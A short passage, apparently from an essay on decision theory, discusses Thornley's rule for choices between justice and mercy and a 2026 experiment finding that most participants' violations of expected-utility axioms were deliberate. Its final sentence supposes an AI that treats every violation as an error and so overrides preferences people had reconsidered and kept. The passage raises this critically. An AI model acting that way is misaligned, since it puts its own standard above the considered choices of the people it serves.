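The example is convincing because every option saves lives, so the administrator can count what they lose by being inconsistent. It is less convincing when someone has to choose between justice and mercy. Thornley's rule lets such a person avoid sure losses without setting an exchange rate between the two. The person may then adopt numbers as a tool for a particular decision, but they were not already committed to them.

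Experiments can test whether people would accept the axioms after thinking about them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, asked people which axioms they agreed with and which gambles they preferred, and let them revise any answers that conflicted. Where the results had a clear interpretation, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The researchers could classify almost half of the participants. Of these, 24% behaved like expected utility maximizers, another 24% made occasional mistakes, and 52% rejected the axioms as a standard for their own choices.

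An AI that treated every violation as an error would be right about some of these people, but for the 52%, it would override preferences they had reconsidered and decided to keep.
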